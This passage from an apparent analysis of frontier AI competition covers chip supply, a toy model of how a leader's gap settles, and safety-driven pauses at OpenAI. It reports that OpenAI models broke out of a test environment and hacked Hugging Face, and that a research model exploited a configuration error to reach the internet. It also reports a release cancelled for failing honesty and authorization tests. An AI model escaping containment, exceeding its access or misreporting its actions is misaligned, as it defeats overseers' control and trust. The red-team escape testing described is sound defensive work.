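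Chip suppliers benefit from keeping several developers in the race, because a supplier that depended on one dominant customer would have to accept that customer's prices. Broadcom's Tan said that part of the company's job is to create sources of financing so that developers like OpenAI and Anthropic can compete on equal terms. But renting compute helps a trailing developer less when chips are scarce, and it can't close a very large gap, since nobody has several spare gigawatts to offer.

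A simple model shows how these forces could balance. Suppose the leader's research goes 20% faster than the follower's, so the gap between them would grow by 0.2 months every month. Suppose also that the follower closes 10% of the gap each month by copying. The gap then settles where the two effects are equal:

gap = 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 months

If automation let the leader go 70% faster, the gap would settle at seven months. The 10% figure is invented, but the model shows why a leader can keep doing more research than its rivals without its lead continuing to grow. For the gap to keep growing, the leader must keep increasing its speed advantage, or copying must keep getting harder for the follower.

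Copying may get harder. A developer whose own agents make discoveries may have even less reason to publish them than the leading US developers have now, and it may keep its best models in-house for longer. The lead in unreleased models would then be the most important one to track.

### Pauses and withheld releases

A developer can also lose time if it decides a model isn't safe enough to train or sell. Such delays have little to do with compute. OpenAI lost several weeks to one in 2026.

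In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs. It said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

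A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October must have begun around 20 September.

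Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI also cancelled the model's October release because it had failed safety and alignment tests, including one for honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized or at telling them what it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

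The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. The frontier usually advances by about one ECI point in that time, but OpenAI probably lost less than that because it continued some of its work. Moving staff time to safety work may have set OpenAI back more. From January to September, the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%, partly because people moved over from other projects.

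The cancelled release had a more visible effect, leaving OpenAI without a new top model for between two and seven weeks longer than it had planned. During that time, Zvi judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. The delay had not pushed OpenAI out of the top two on the ECI by 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 held those places. The delay may have lost OpenAI some sales, but people familiar with the company's weak autumn blamed it on the reception of GPT-6.2 itself.

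Anthropic has also held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. Zvi reads the company's prospectus to mean that it will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

A longer pause in training could change the ranking more easily than a few extra gigawatts could. If OpenAI meets its plan for 2027, its compute would give it a lead of about two months over Anthropic, after accounting for better algorithms. OpenAI would lose that lead if it stopped training for two months and Anthropic didn't. If both stopped for the same two months, the gap between them wouldn't change, but other developers would have two more months to learn from the models already on sale.
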